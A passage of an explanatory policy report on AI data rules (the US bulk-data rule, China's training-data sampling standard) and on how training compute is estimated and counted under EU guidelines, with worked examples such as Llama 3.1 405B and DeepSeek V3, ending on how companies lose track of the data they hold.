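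| Certain personal identifiers, such as social security numbers | More than 100,000 US persons |

If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold for any of them applies. Health data on 6,000 people is below the threshold by itself, but if the dataset also contains location data from 200 phones, the threshold falls to 1,000 and the dataset counts as bulk.

The definition in the Department of Justice's *Title 28* regulations adds up transactions between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months. Suppose a company sends a Chinese vendor location data from 600 phones in March and 500 in September. If all the phones are different, the total is 1,100, which exceeds the threshold. If 200 phones appear in both batches, the total is 900, which does not. The company therefore needs to know how much data it sent and whose it was. The rule also counts anonymised and encrypted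 data, but removing names may make it harder for the company to tell whether two batches describe the same people.

The rule generally prohibits selling or licensing bulk data, as well as deals that give access to bulk genomic or similar biological data. It allows vendor, employment and some investment agreements if the company meets federal security requirements. Selling health records on 20,000 Americans to a Chinese company would be prohibited, but hiring that company to store them could be lawful with the required safeguards. The rule covers any amount of data about government personnel or sensitive government sites. It excludes information lawfully available from widely distributed media, which includes much of the public web.

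Companies must keep records of covered transactions, provide information on demand and report certain prohibited deals that they reject. They do not have to file regular reports on all the data they hold. Since October 2025, companies making restricted deals have also needed a compliance programme and audits.

In writing the rule, the Department of Justice discussed AI mainly as a way to exploit personal data. It argued that AI makes foreign access to such data more dangerous, and cited a 2020 intelligence assessment that AI would help China identify people abroad to target with propaganda or censorship. Its fact sheet also quoted a congressional committee's warning that China was collecting Americans' data "to advance its AI goals". An AI company can still fall under the rule. In one example in the regulations, a chatbot can reproduce the bulk health data used to train it, and its developer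 is prohibited from knowingly selling access to someone covered by the rule. The developer has to know what is in the training data to recognize that risk.

### China's sampling standard

China's rules for public generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources of training data. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee turned this requirement into numerical tests in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on such tests when they review services that must register before launch.

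TC260-003 requires a developer to sample a source before collecting from it, and prohibits using the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". The developer must check the data again after collection, with the same 5% limit. "Illegal or unhealthy" content covers 20 kinds of material defined in Chinese internet rules, including political content that would be lawful in many other countries.

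The developer must then test random samples from the whole training dataset. Staff examine at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be free of the standard's 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to infringement of intellectual property. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

For the manual test, a developer does not need to know what every item contains. If about 4% of the items are unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 will usually give a figure within 0.6 percentage points of the true share, however large the dataset is. But the sample has to come from all the training data. If one team's files are missing from the company's inventory, the developer cannot sample them, and the dataset may pass only because the worst material was left out.

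Developers also need documents for each source: a licence for open-source data, a contract for purchased data, and collection records for data they gathered themselves. These documents would also help with the EU summary, but it requires quantities by source, which a licence or contract may not state.

### The data rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Numbers | Required disclosure or record | Status in December 2026 |
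|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market | Three size bands; public datasets above 3%; top 10% of crawled domains (smaller firms: 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer) | Public summary of training content | In force since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk use | None | Data-governance practices; documentation of data origins, selection, labelling and cleaning for authorities and assessors | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
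| California, AB 2013 | Making a generative AI system available to Californians | None; data points may be given as a range | Public summary covering twelve items | In force since January 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 30 | Processing personal data | Exemption below 250 employees, with exceptions; proposal to raise it to 750 | Internal record of processing, shown to the authority on request | In force since May 2018 |
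| US bulk-data rule | Transactions that could give countries of concern or linked parties access | More than 100 to 100,000 people, or 1,000 devices, depending on the data | Transaction records; information on demand; compliance programme and audits for restricted deals | In force since April 2025; further duties since October 2025 |
| China's generative AI standard | Offering generative AI services to the public in China | 5% limit on unlawful or "unhealthy" content; pass rates of 96% and 98% in samples | Sampling results and proof of sources, for security assessment | National standard in effect since November 2025; formally voluntary |

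## How is training compute counted, and how far apart can two honest counts be?

Engineers can estimate training compute from the chips used, or from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. When a company has all the figures, the two estimates are usually within a factor of two. Much larger gaps arise when people disagree about which computation to include. For instance, an older model that helps train a new one may have taken more compute than the new model itself.

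### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, so the total is about 10^24 FLOP. If the company adds or removes chips during the run, it calculates each period separately and adds the results.

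Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to establish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips rarely run close to their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish.

Engineers normally calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. The number of operations per token comes from the model's architecture, so a mistake in it will affect both the architecture estimate and any hardware estimate that uses this utilisation figure. Comparing the two estimates can still reveal mistakes in the number of chips, hours or tokens.

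The hardware method works for any training technique, as long as the company controls the chips. It is less useful if the law counts only some techniques, because it cannot separate the compute used by techniques that shared chips.

### Counting from the model

The architecture method uses the number of parameters and the number of tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The six is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token by multiplying a value by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error in that prediction, takes four more, two to calculate how the parameter should change and two to pass the error back to the previous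 layer of the model.

The number of operations per parameter changes if the company trains only part of a model. Parameters that it keeps fixed ("frozen") still take part in the forward pass and pass errors back, but the company doesn't need to calculate updates for them. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter.

The amount of data can affect training compute more than the size of the model does. The European Commission's guidelines include estimates for eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23. Of these two, only the smaller model is above the indicative threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

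### Llama 3.1 405B as a worked example

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to try both methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the training budget the team reports.

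The simple formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. For each token, the number of operations this adds is roughly six times the number of layers (126), times the model's width (16,384, the number of values representing a token), times the length of the text in tokens. Attention adds 4% to the simple estimate for texts of about 8,000 tokens and 67% for texts of about 131,000. Only about 5% of Llama's training used texts that long, so the overall increase is about 7%. Erben and colleagues reach 4.06 × 10^25 operations with a detailed calculation of this kind.

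The European Commission allows the simple formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It treats a model as large if its parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its input. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose paper the Commission's guidelines cite for the formula, compare a twelfth of the tokens with the model's width instead. For a text of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, which is far below Llama's 405 billion parameters but two-thirds of its width. If a company trained a similar model entirely on texts of that length, the Commission's test would let it use the simple formula, which would miss 40% of the operations.

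For the hardware estimate, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when the texts were very long. The model card does not divide the hours among these three stages of training, so the best available choice is to use 41%, with 38% and 43% as the lower and upper limits.

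| Method | Main figures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed formula | The same, plus attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | 30.84 million chip-hours at 989 trillion operations per second | 4.5 × 10^25 (4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 at 38% to 43%) |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | The same chip-hours and peak speed | 5.5 × 10^25 |

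The last row assumes 50% utilisation, as the European Commission does in its hardware examples. A company that had lost its utilisation records might reasonably use that figure, and its estimate would be 45% higher than the simple formula gives.

Even with Meta's own utilisation figure, the hardware estimate is about a tenth higher than the estimate from the detailed formula. This may be partly because the chip-hours cover training in general, while the token count covers only pre-training. But Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one of the later stages, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They also estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by about 1%. Restarts and idle time may account for some of the remaining difference, but Meta's published figures are not enough to tell.

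### How far the two methods differ

The compute estimates for Llama are closer together than most. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on architecture for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work that put the maximum difference at about a factor of two. The standard deviation in their own comparison was large, at 0.68, so the estimates for a few models may differ by more than that maximum.

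To deal with the difference, they recommend that companies report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Their annex gives the harmonic mean instead. The choice of mean makes almost no difference for Llama, but it could matter near a threshold. If one method gives 7.2 × 10^24 and the other 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean puts the model above 10^25.

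The European Commission lets providers choose any method, rather than adopting either mean, so long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is within the 30% margin. Two teams could therefore report figures for the same model that differ by almost a factor of two.

The Commission's 30% margin is much wider than those proposed earlier. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, presumed that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses the same 5%. The Forum's limit applies to simplifications in the arithmetic, such as ignoring minor operations, whereas the Commission's 30% covers the whole estimate, including guesses about training that has not yet happened.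 A developer with complete logs could often meet the 5% limit for a finished run, but would find it much harder to forecast a run that accurately.

### Number formats and sparse models

Chips work faster but less precisely when they store each number in a training run with fewer bits. According to Nvidia, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format. The Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues explain that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with more precise numbers performs only slightly better.

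The format still affects the hardware estimate, because the peak speed has to match the format the company used. Meta measured Llama's 41% utilisation against the 16-bit speed, so multiplying it by the 8-bit speed would double the estimate to 9 × 10^25. Companies often switch between formats during training, so they need to know which one they used for each part of the run. When a company cannot separate the formats, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest format and accept that the result may be too high.

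Very low precision is harder to fit into the rules. BitNet models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on single bits. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce a count of 10^26 to less than 3 × 10^24. But they get 0.16 by comparing how much energy the operations use, not how many there are, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all operations equally.

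Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. The most common kind is a mixture of experts, which contains many smaller networks and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the active parameters are counted, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 6 × 10^25 if all of them are, well above it.

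The lower figure is correct because inactive parameters add no operations. The AI Office's draft specified active parameters. The final guidelines refer to the "total number of model parameters" but limit the formula to dense models, for which the two numbers are the same. Someone who overlooked the word "dense" could overstate V3's compute by a factor of 18. Providers of sparse models have other options, such as using the hardware method or multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each.

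### Which computation to include

According to a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory paragraph before its articles), cumulative compute covers activities intended to improve a model's abilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission therefore counts all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test, counting computation only if it either directly changed the final model's parameters or produced training material that depended on the state of the model at that moment.

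| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating unpublished synthetic data | Not covered | Counted, including samples later discarded | Left out if other models could use the data |
| Training a teacher model | Not covered | Left out | Normally left out |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Discarded branches left out | Left out if people only learned from them | Left out |
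| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Left out | Not covered |
| Models trained separately, then combined | All counted if the developer trains them further together | All counted | Depends on how the developer combines them |
| Safety testing | Not covered | Left out | Left out |
| Safety training | No exemption | Counted | Counted |

The Commission also uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 criterion, it counts only computation that contributes directly to changes in the parameters, but it uses the broader cumulative total to decide whether a model exceeds 10^25. A provider may therefore need two totals for the same model, only one of which includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

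#### Synthetic data

The Commission disagrees most clearly with Erben and colleagues about synthetic data, which developers produce with AI models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it could not have found the best ten without generating the others. But if the company uses none of the data from a failed experiment, it doesn't count the computation used to generate that data. A company that keeps one sample from a large batch may therefore report a higher total than one that discards the whole batch.

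Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that could train any model. They compare such data to text written by people, whose production nobody counts, and an auditor often cannot tell whether a model wrote a text, or which one. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. However, they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, which the Commission could hardly ignore.

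Erben and colleagues count the computation used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero, a system for playing the board game Go, learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took only about 10^11. Leaving out the games would have missed more than 99% of the computation. An engineer who applied the simple formula only to the training step would therefore get far too low a total.

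Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute for language models too. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the data, so Microsoft may not have known exactly how much compute was used. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data, so they can be lower than a total under the EU's rules even when both are correct.

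The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data from the compute count because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer could exploit this by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues warned of the same problem with half-finished models.

It is less clear whether to count the compute used when AI models help prepare data that people wrote. Meta, for example, used a classifier based on Llama 2 to rank documents by quality. Erben and colleagues leave out data preparation. The Commission does not mention it, but its general rule seems to include it, because better data improves the model. Developers now also use models to build practice environments, including their tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI says current counting rules do not neatly capture this work.

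#### Teachers and reward models

Training a teacher model can take far more computation than training the student model that learns from it. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI. Meta more recently used the same approach to train smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. A rule that counts only the student's training can therefore give a low total for a very capable model.

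Casper and colleagues want to count the teacher model's compute to prevent loopholes. Otherwise, a developer could put most of its computation into a model it never releases and sell only the student. They designed their seven accounting principles to make rules harder to evade, avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, and produce consistent results across companies and jurisdictions.

Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to assign a student model a share of its teacher's compute, because nobody can say how much of the teacher's ability passes to the student. If all of the teacher's compute counted, a company that distils ten small models from one teacher would add the same compute to ten totals, which might put ten modest models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute the teacher uses during the student's training. The Commission's exemption likewise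 covers only the teacher's own training, so if the teacher generates unpublished text for the student, the provider must count the compute used to generate it.

The Commission does not count the computation used to train reward models, which are separate models that score another model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the scores strongly affects what a model learns, and notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

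#### Experiments and repeated calculations

There is little disagreement about failed experiments. Erben and colleagues regard them as contributions to general knowledge, much like published research that a company reads. They may also use little compute compared with the final run. To decide how large Llama 3.1 405B should be, Meta first trained a series of small models, each using at most about 10^22 operations. A hundred runs at that limit would use 10^24 operations, less than 3% of the final model's total.

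Leaving out earlier research and experiments can also mislead people about cost. In its 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that this left out earlier research and experiments, so the figure covers one training run, not what the company spent to develop the model. Lawmakers who set a cost threshold, like the $100 million test that New York dropped, would have to specify which of the two costs counts.

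To save memory, developers sometimes delete intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations for each parameter and token instead of six, a third more, without training the model any further. The Forum and the Commission both exclude these repeated operations. The architecture formula leaves them out automatically, but an engineer who measures everything the chips did must subtract them.

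#### Combined models

Some developers build a new model from several existing ones, for example by averaging their parameters. The European Commission adds up the computation used for all the existing models. The Frontier Model Forum does this only if the developer has trained the combination further as one model, so it would count a chatbot and a separate safety filter as two models.

Erben and colleagues use different rules for different ways of combining models. They count the base once, plus the extra training each model received, when a developer averages the parameters of two models that started from the same base. For a mixture of experts built from existing models, they would count only the largest. If the mixture combined ten models that each took 9 × 10^24 operations, Erben and colleagues would count 9 × 10^24, while the Commission would count 9 × 10^25. They argue that combining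 models adds less ability than their summed computation suggests, but admit that a developer could use their rule to hide computation. The Commission's rule is safer for a legal threshold, though it may include some models that are not especially capable.

#### Safety work

If safety training counts towards the threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to do less safety training, which is the kind of incentive Casper and colleagues want to avoid. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it is often hard to tell whether a technique makes a model safer or more capable, and many techniques do both. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control.

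The Commission decides which compute counts based on whether the work changes the model. Providers can leave out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but must count safety training because it changes the parameters. This rule is easy to apply, and providers never have to reveal or defend their reasons for using a technique. It also gives them no reason to run fewer tests to stay below the threshold, though they still have an incentive to do less safety training.

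### One project, three totals

In an invented example, a company trains a model partly on text generated by its own older, larger model. The older model generated ten samples for every one the company kept. The company has not published any of the samples, and every figure in its records is exact.

| Work | Operations | Erben and colleagues | Commission | Commission's rule plus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
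| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Later training | 1 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing the synthetic data | 5 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Training the older model | 2 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Failed experiments | 2 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Safety tests | 5 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| **Total** | | **7 × 10^24** | **1.2 × 10^25** | **3.2 × 10^25** |

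The model's training compute is below 10^25 when counted using Erben and colleagues' two questions, but above it under the Commission's guidelines, so the company must notify the Commission. Counting the teacher model's compute as well, as Casper and colleagues propose, makes the total more than four times the lowest figure. Even a 30% underestimate would not explain the gap between the first two totals, since correcting for it would raise 7 × 10^24 to only 9.1 × 10^24.

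The company could also lower its total without changing the model. If it published the synthetic data before training, the Commission's exemption for public data might bring the total back to 7 × 10^24. The guidelines do not say whether the company would also have to publish the discarded samples, which made up nine-tenths of those it generated.

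## Which companies know how much compute they use, and which do not?

Large developers almost certainly know how many chips they used to pre-train a model, and for how long. They are less likely to know the cumulative total that the EU asks for, which can include the compute used for years of later training and to generate text bought from another company's model. Companies that adapt someone else's model often do not know how much compute the original developer used, though most of them do not need to.

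### Why large developers should know

Erben and colleagues infer that developers know their compute well, because a large training run costs so much that a company has to plan it. They describe what a developer would typically know at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, it knows the maximum compute it could have. One to three months before, it has a rough parameter count and amount of data, and in the following weeks it tests its settings on smaller models. Shortly before the run begins, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips, and by then it can forecast the total compute with high confidence.

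The Commission appears to share this view. A Commission spokesperson says in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the 10^23 criterion covers their models.

But Erben and colleagues had little direct evidence. They relied on limited public data, informal conversations with employees, and what they call "fundamental economic principles". Their study gives different dates for the moment of certainty, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training. To estimate the compute used in one later stage of Llama 3.1 405B's training, they assumed 1,000 tokens per example and guessed how many examples Meta processed at a time, although Meta had published more than most developers. They found that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its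 training methods or how it divided its compute.

The high cost of pre-training is a convincing reason to expect companies to track the compute it uses. Meta and DeepSeek have both published chip-hours for their main training runs, so they evidently recorded them, and any company that rents chips gets a bill. But high costs mainly encourage a company to watch its spending and keep its chips busy. It has much less reason to work out which model each operation belongs to, unless a law requires it.

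### From spending to operations

Most of the compute that developers buy for research never goes into the final training of a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
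| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Neither prospectus gave the cost of each final training run, so Denain and Wu converted estimates of the operations used to train each model into dollars. The results are rough. Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost but could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The results also show final runs as a share of spending, and their share of operations is probably larger because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

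The rest of the R&D money paid for some work that a company can leave out under the Commission's counting rules, such as failed experiments, and some that it must count, such as generating synthetic data, even if the data is unpublished. If a tenth of OpenAI's remaining R&D spending in 2024 had gone on such data, that would have been about $450 million, nearly as much as all its final runs cost. A company that records all this work only as "research" cannot tell how much of the compute to add to a model's total.

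A company's development budget can rise while its final training runs use less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

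Even the bill for a single training run does not show how many operations the chips performed. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has the same peak speed as the H100. On those assumptions, a $50 million bill could cover between 8.9 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company knows the hourly price it paid, but without utilisation records its highest estimate would still be more than twice its lowest.

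### Where companies lose count

If a chip trains one model while it answers users' questions with another, one utilisation figure covers both jobs, so the company cannot tell from it how much of the work was training. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs, because managing the chips' memory is difficult when several models share them. A company could reserve separate chips for the work it has to count, but sending data between the two groups of chips may slow the work. It could instead log the tokens each job processes and estimate the compute from the token count and the size of the model.

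A company would overstate its total compute if it applied its pre-training utilisation rate to the hours spent on reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for this work in the body of their article, and 1% to 10% in the appendix. A million H800 hours would come to about 9 × 10^23 operations at 25% utilisation, the middle of their range for pre-training, but less than 4 × 10^23 at 10%.

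OpenAI and Z.ai both get compute from several suppliers. OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so its suppliers' bills covered nearly all the compute it used. Z.ai rents most of its computing power but also owns some equipment. Its prospectus reports the fees it paid to outside suppliers but does not separately report spending on its own research hardware, so the $216 million in the table is incomplete.

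Developers also rent from one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents some of the capacity of its own large data centres to Anthropic and Google. A developer that trains a model on both rented and owned chips has to combine invoices with its own job logs. The two may not match, because an invoice for reserved chips includes idle hours. The Commission also counts later development that another firm does for the provider, so the provider needs its contractors' logs too.

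Erben and colleagues expect some developers to move towards continuous training, in which a model keeps learning and no run has a clear start or end. There is then no obvious moment to add up the total compute. To limit the paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let companies skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of a model's compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This could let a model just over a threshold go unnoticed, and a company would still need a rough count of everything it skipped to know it was below 20%. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

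**Models behind a paid interface.** A developer that trains on text from another company's closed model knows how much text it bought, but usually not how much compute was used to generate it. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a trillion tokens would take 10^23 operations from a model with 50 billion active parameters, and 10^24 from one with 500 billion. Only the seller knows which figure is closer. If this compute counts towards the buyer's cumulative total, the buyer would have to guess the size of the seller's model and explain the guess in any notification.

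### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission uses the one-third test for downstream modifiers only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The limit depends on the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A single fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

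If a modifier can neither know nor estimate how much compute the original model used, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for one without. These limits are usually stricter than the normal one, which is a third of the original model's compute, because most models with systemic risk have used more than 10^25 operations and most other general-purpose models more than 10^23. A modifier therefore has little to gain from not knowing the original figure.

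For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. If a company then trains the model further on 10 billion tokens of medical text, it adds 4.8 × 10^20 operations, or less than 0.1% of the original. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company only has to compare 10 billion tokens with 15 trillion. Even if it had underestimated its own compute by a factor of a hundred, the modification would still be well below a third of the original compute.

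The table shows how the result changes with more training:

| Further training | Operations | Share of the original | Over a third of the original (2.4 × 10^23)? | Over the fallback limit (3.3 × 10^22)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^20 | 0.07% | No | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 7% | No | Yes |
| 3 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^23 | 20% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

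If a company modifies the model using between about 700 billion and 5 trillion tokens, whether it counts as a provider depends on whether it knows how the original developer trained the model. Suppose the company uses 3 trillion tokens to adapt the model to a new group of languages, and the developer has published the parameters but not the amount of training data. The modification is below a third of the original training compute only if the developer used more than 9 trillion tokens. Estimates based on comparable models might range from 5 to 15 trillion. The Commission does not say how good an estimate must be to avoid the fallback, under which the company would be a provider, but this range is much wider than the 30% margin the Commission allows elsewhere.

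A company that builds on another developer's model may not find the training compute in that developer's documentation. The European Commission lists what providers must tell such companies, including the model's architecture, its parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not mention training compute or the number of tokens.

Heavy reinforcement learning can also bring a modifier close to the one-third limit. DeepSeek's later training for R1 took about a fifth of the model's total compute, or about a quarter of the compute used before it. If another company had done this training and estimated its compute at the same amount, an underestimate of 25% would mean it had actually reached the limit. The two usual methods of estimating compute can differ by more than 25%.

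A company that fine-tunes a closed model through a paid interface may not know how much compute was used to train the original model or to fine-tune it. It cannot calculate its own compute because it cannot see how many parameters the model has or which chips the seller uses. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may decide who counts as the modifier in such cases. That would often make the seller responsible, and the seller has the logs needed to calculate the compute.

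A company that modifies a model and passes the test only has to document its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few companies to pass the test now, but more to do so as they use more compute for modifications.

### What companies disclose

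*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they tell the public. Nine of the indicators concerned compute, including the hardware, the energy used and how companies allocate their computing power. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and what happens to models after release. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also made some indicators stricter.

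The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

A company that does not disclose its compute use may still know it. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, and gave its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it had the third-highest score in the index. Since it had produced a compute total before, the missing 2025 figure is poor evidence that it had stopped tracking compute.

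Developers can have commercial reasons to keep their training compute private. If a company has published a model's parameter count, anyone who learns its training compute can estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the compute by six times the parameter count. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard the size of their datasets as proprietary. A company can also report its compute to the AI Office in confidence, which would not raise its score in an index of public information.

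Outsiders can be very unsure how much compute was used to train a model even when its developer knows exactly. The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 126 that might have been. The developers of those 126 models may know whether they exceeded that threshold.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the index, describes the AI industry as "withholding key information". This assumes that companies have the information. The index cannot show whether they do, because a company that has never added up the compute used in its later training gets the same score for compute disclosure as one that keeps the exact total secret.

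## Why do companies lose track of the data they hold?

Unlike buying chips, copying a dataset costs almost nothing. Most employees who can read a dataset can also copy it, and no invoice records the new copy. A company may therefore know how many terabytes it stores but not what they contain, who supplied them or which models were trained on them.

### How records go missing

Suppose a customer writes to a software company's support team and pastes in a letter from her doctor to explain a late payment. The support system saves her message in a field called "comments". Each night an automatic job copies all messages to a central data warehouse, where an analyst builds a table of complaints about billing. Another team takes a sample of the messages to train a model that drafts replies. Within a week the letter is in four places, plus the backups, but the company's data inventory probably lists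 only the support system.

The analyst's table is hard to trace because it no longer looks like its source. She may have renamed the columns, added sales figures and removed the customers' account numbers. Anyone who later searches for this customer's number will miss the table, although the letter is still in it. Removing account numbers is a normal way to protect privacy, but it also makes the data harder to find.

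Free-text fields make data hard to track even in the original system. Staff know what to expect in a field called "date of birth", but people can type anything into "comments", including details about their health. If the company builds its inventory from field names, it will not know that it holds this health data.

Logs and backups are easy to forget because engineers keep them to fix faults and rarely think of them as collections of data. A log may contain the full text of every request that failed. A backup can preserve a table that the company deleted from its live systems years ago, and staff may have to restore the backup before they can search it.

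A company that buys another firm also acquires its databases, along with whatever documentation the firm kept. The people who understood those databases may leave soon afterwards. Knowledge is also lost on a smaller scale whenever an engineer changes jobs. She may leave behind a file of her filter settings with no record of why she chose them.

Databases also tend to store data without recording why it was collected. A phone number looks the same whether its owner gave it for security or for marketing. Facebook once suggested friends and targeted advertisements using phone numbers that users had provided to protect their accounts, according to the technology news site Motherboard. The company stopped after journalists and academic researchers discovered the practice.

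If nobody recorded why a company holds a dataset or what permission it has to use the data, the company can find out only by asking people who may no longer work there.

### Staff who use AI tools without approval

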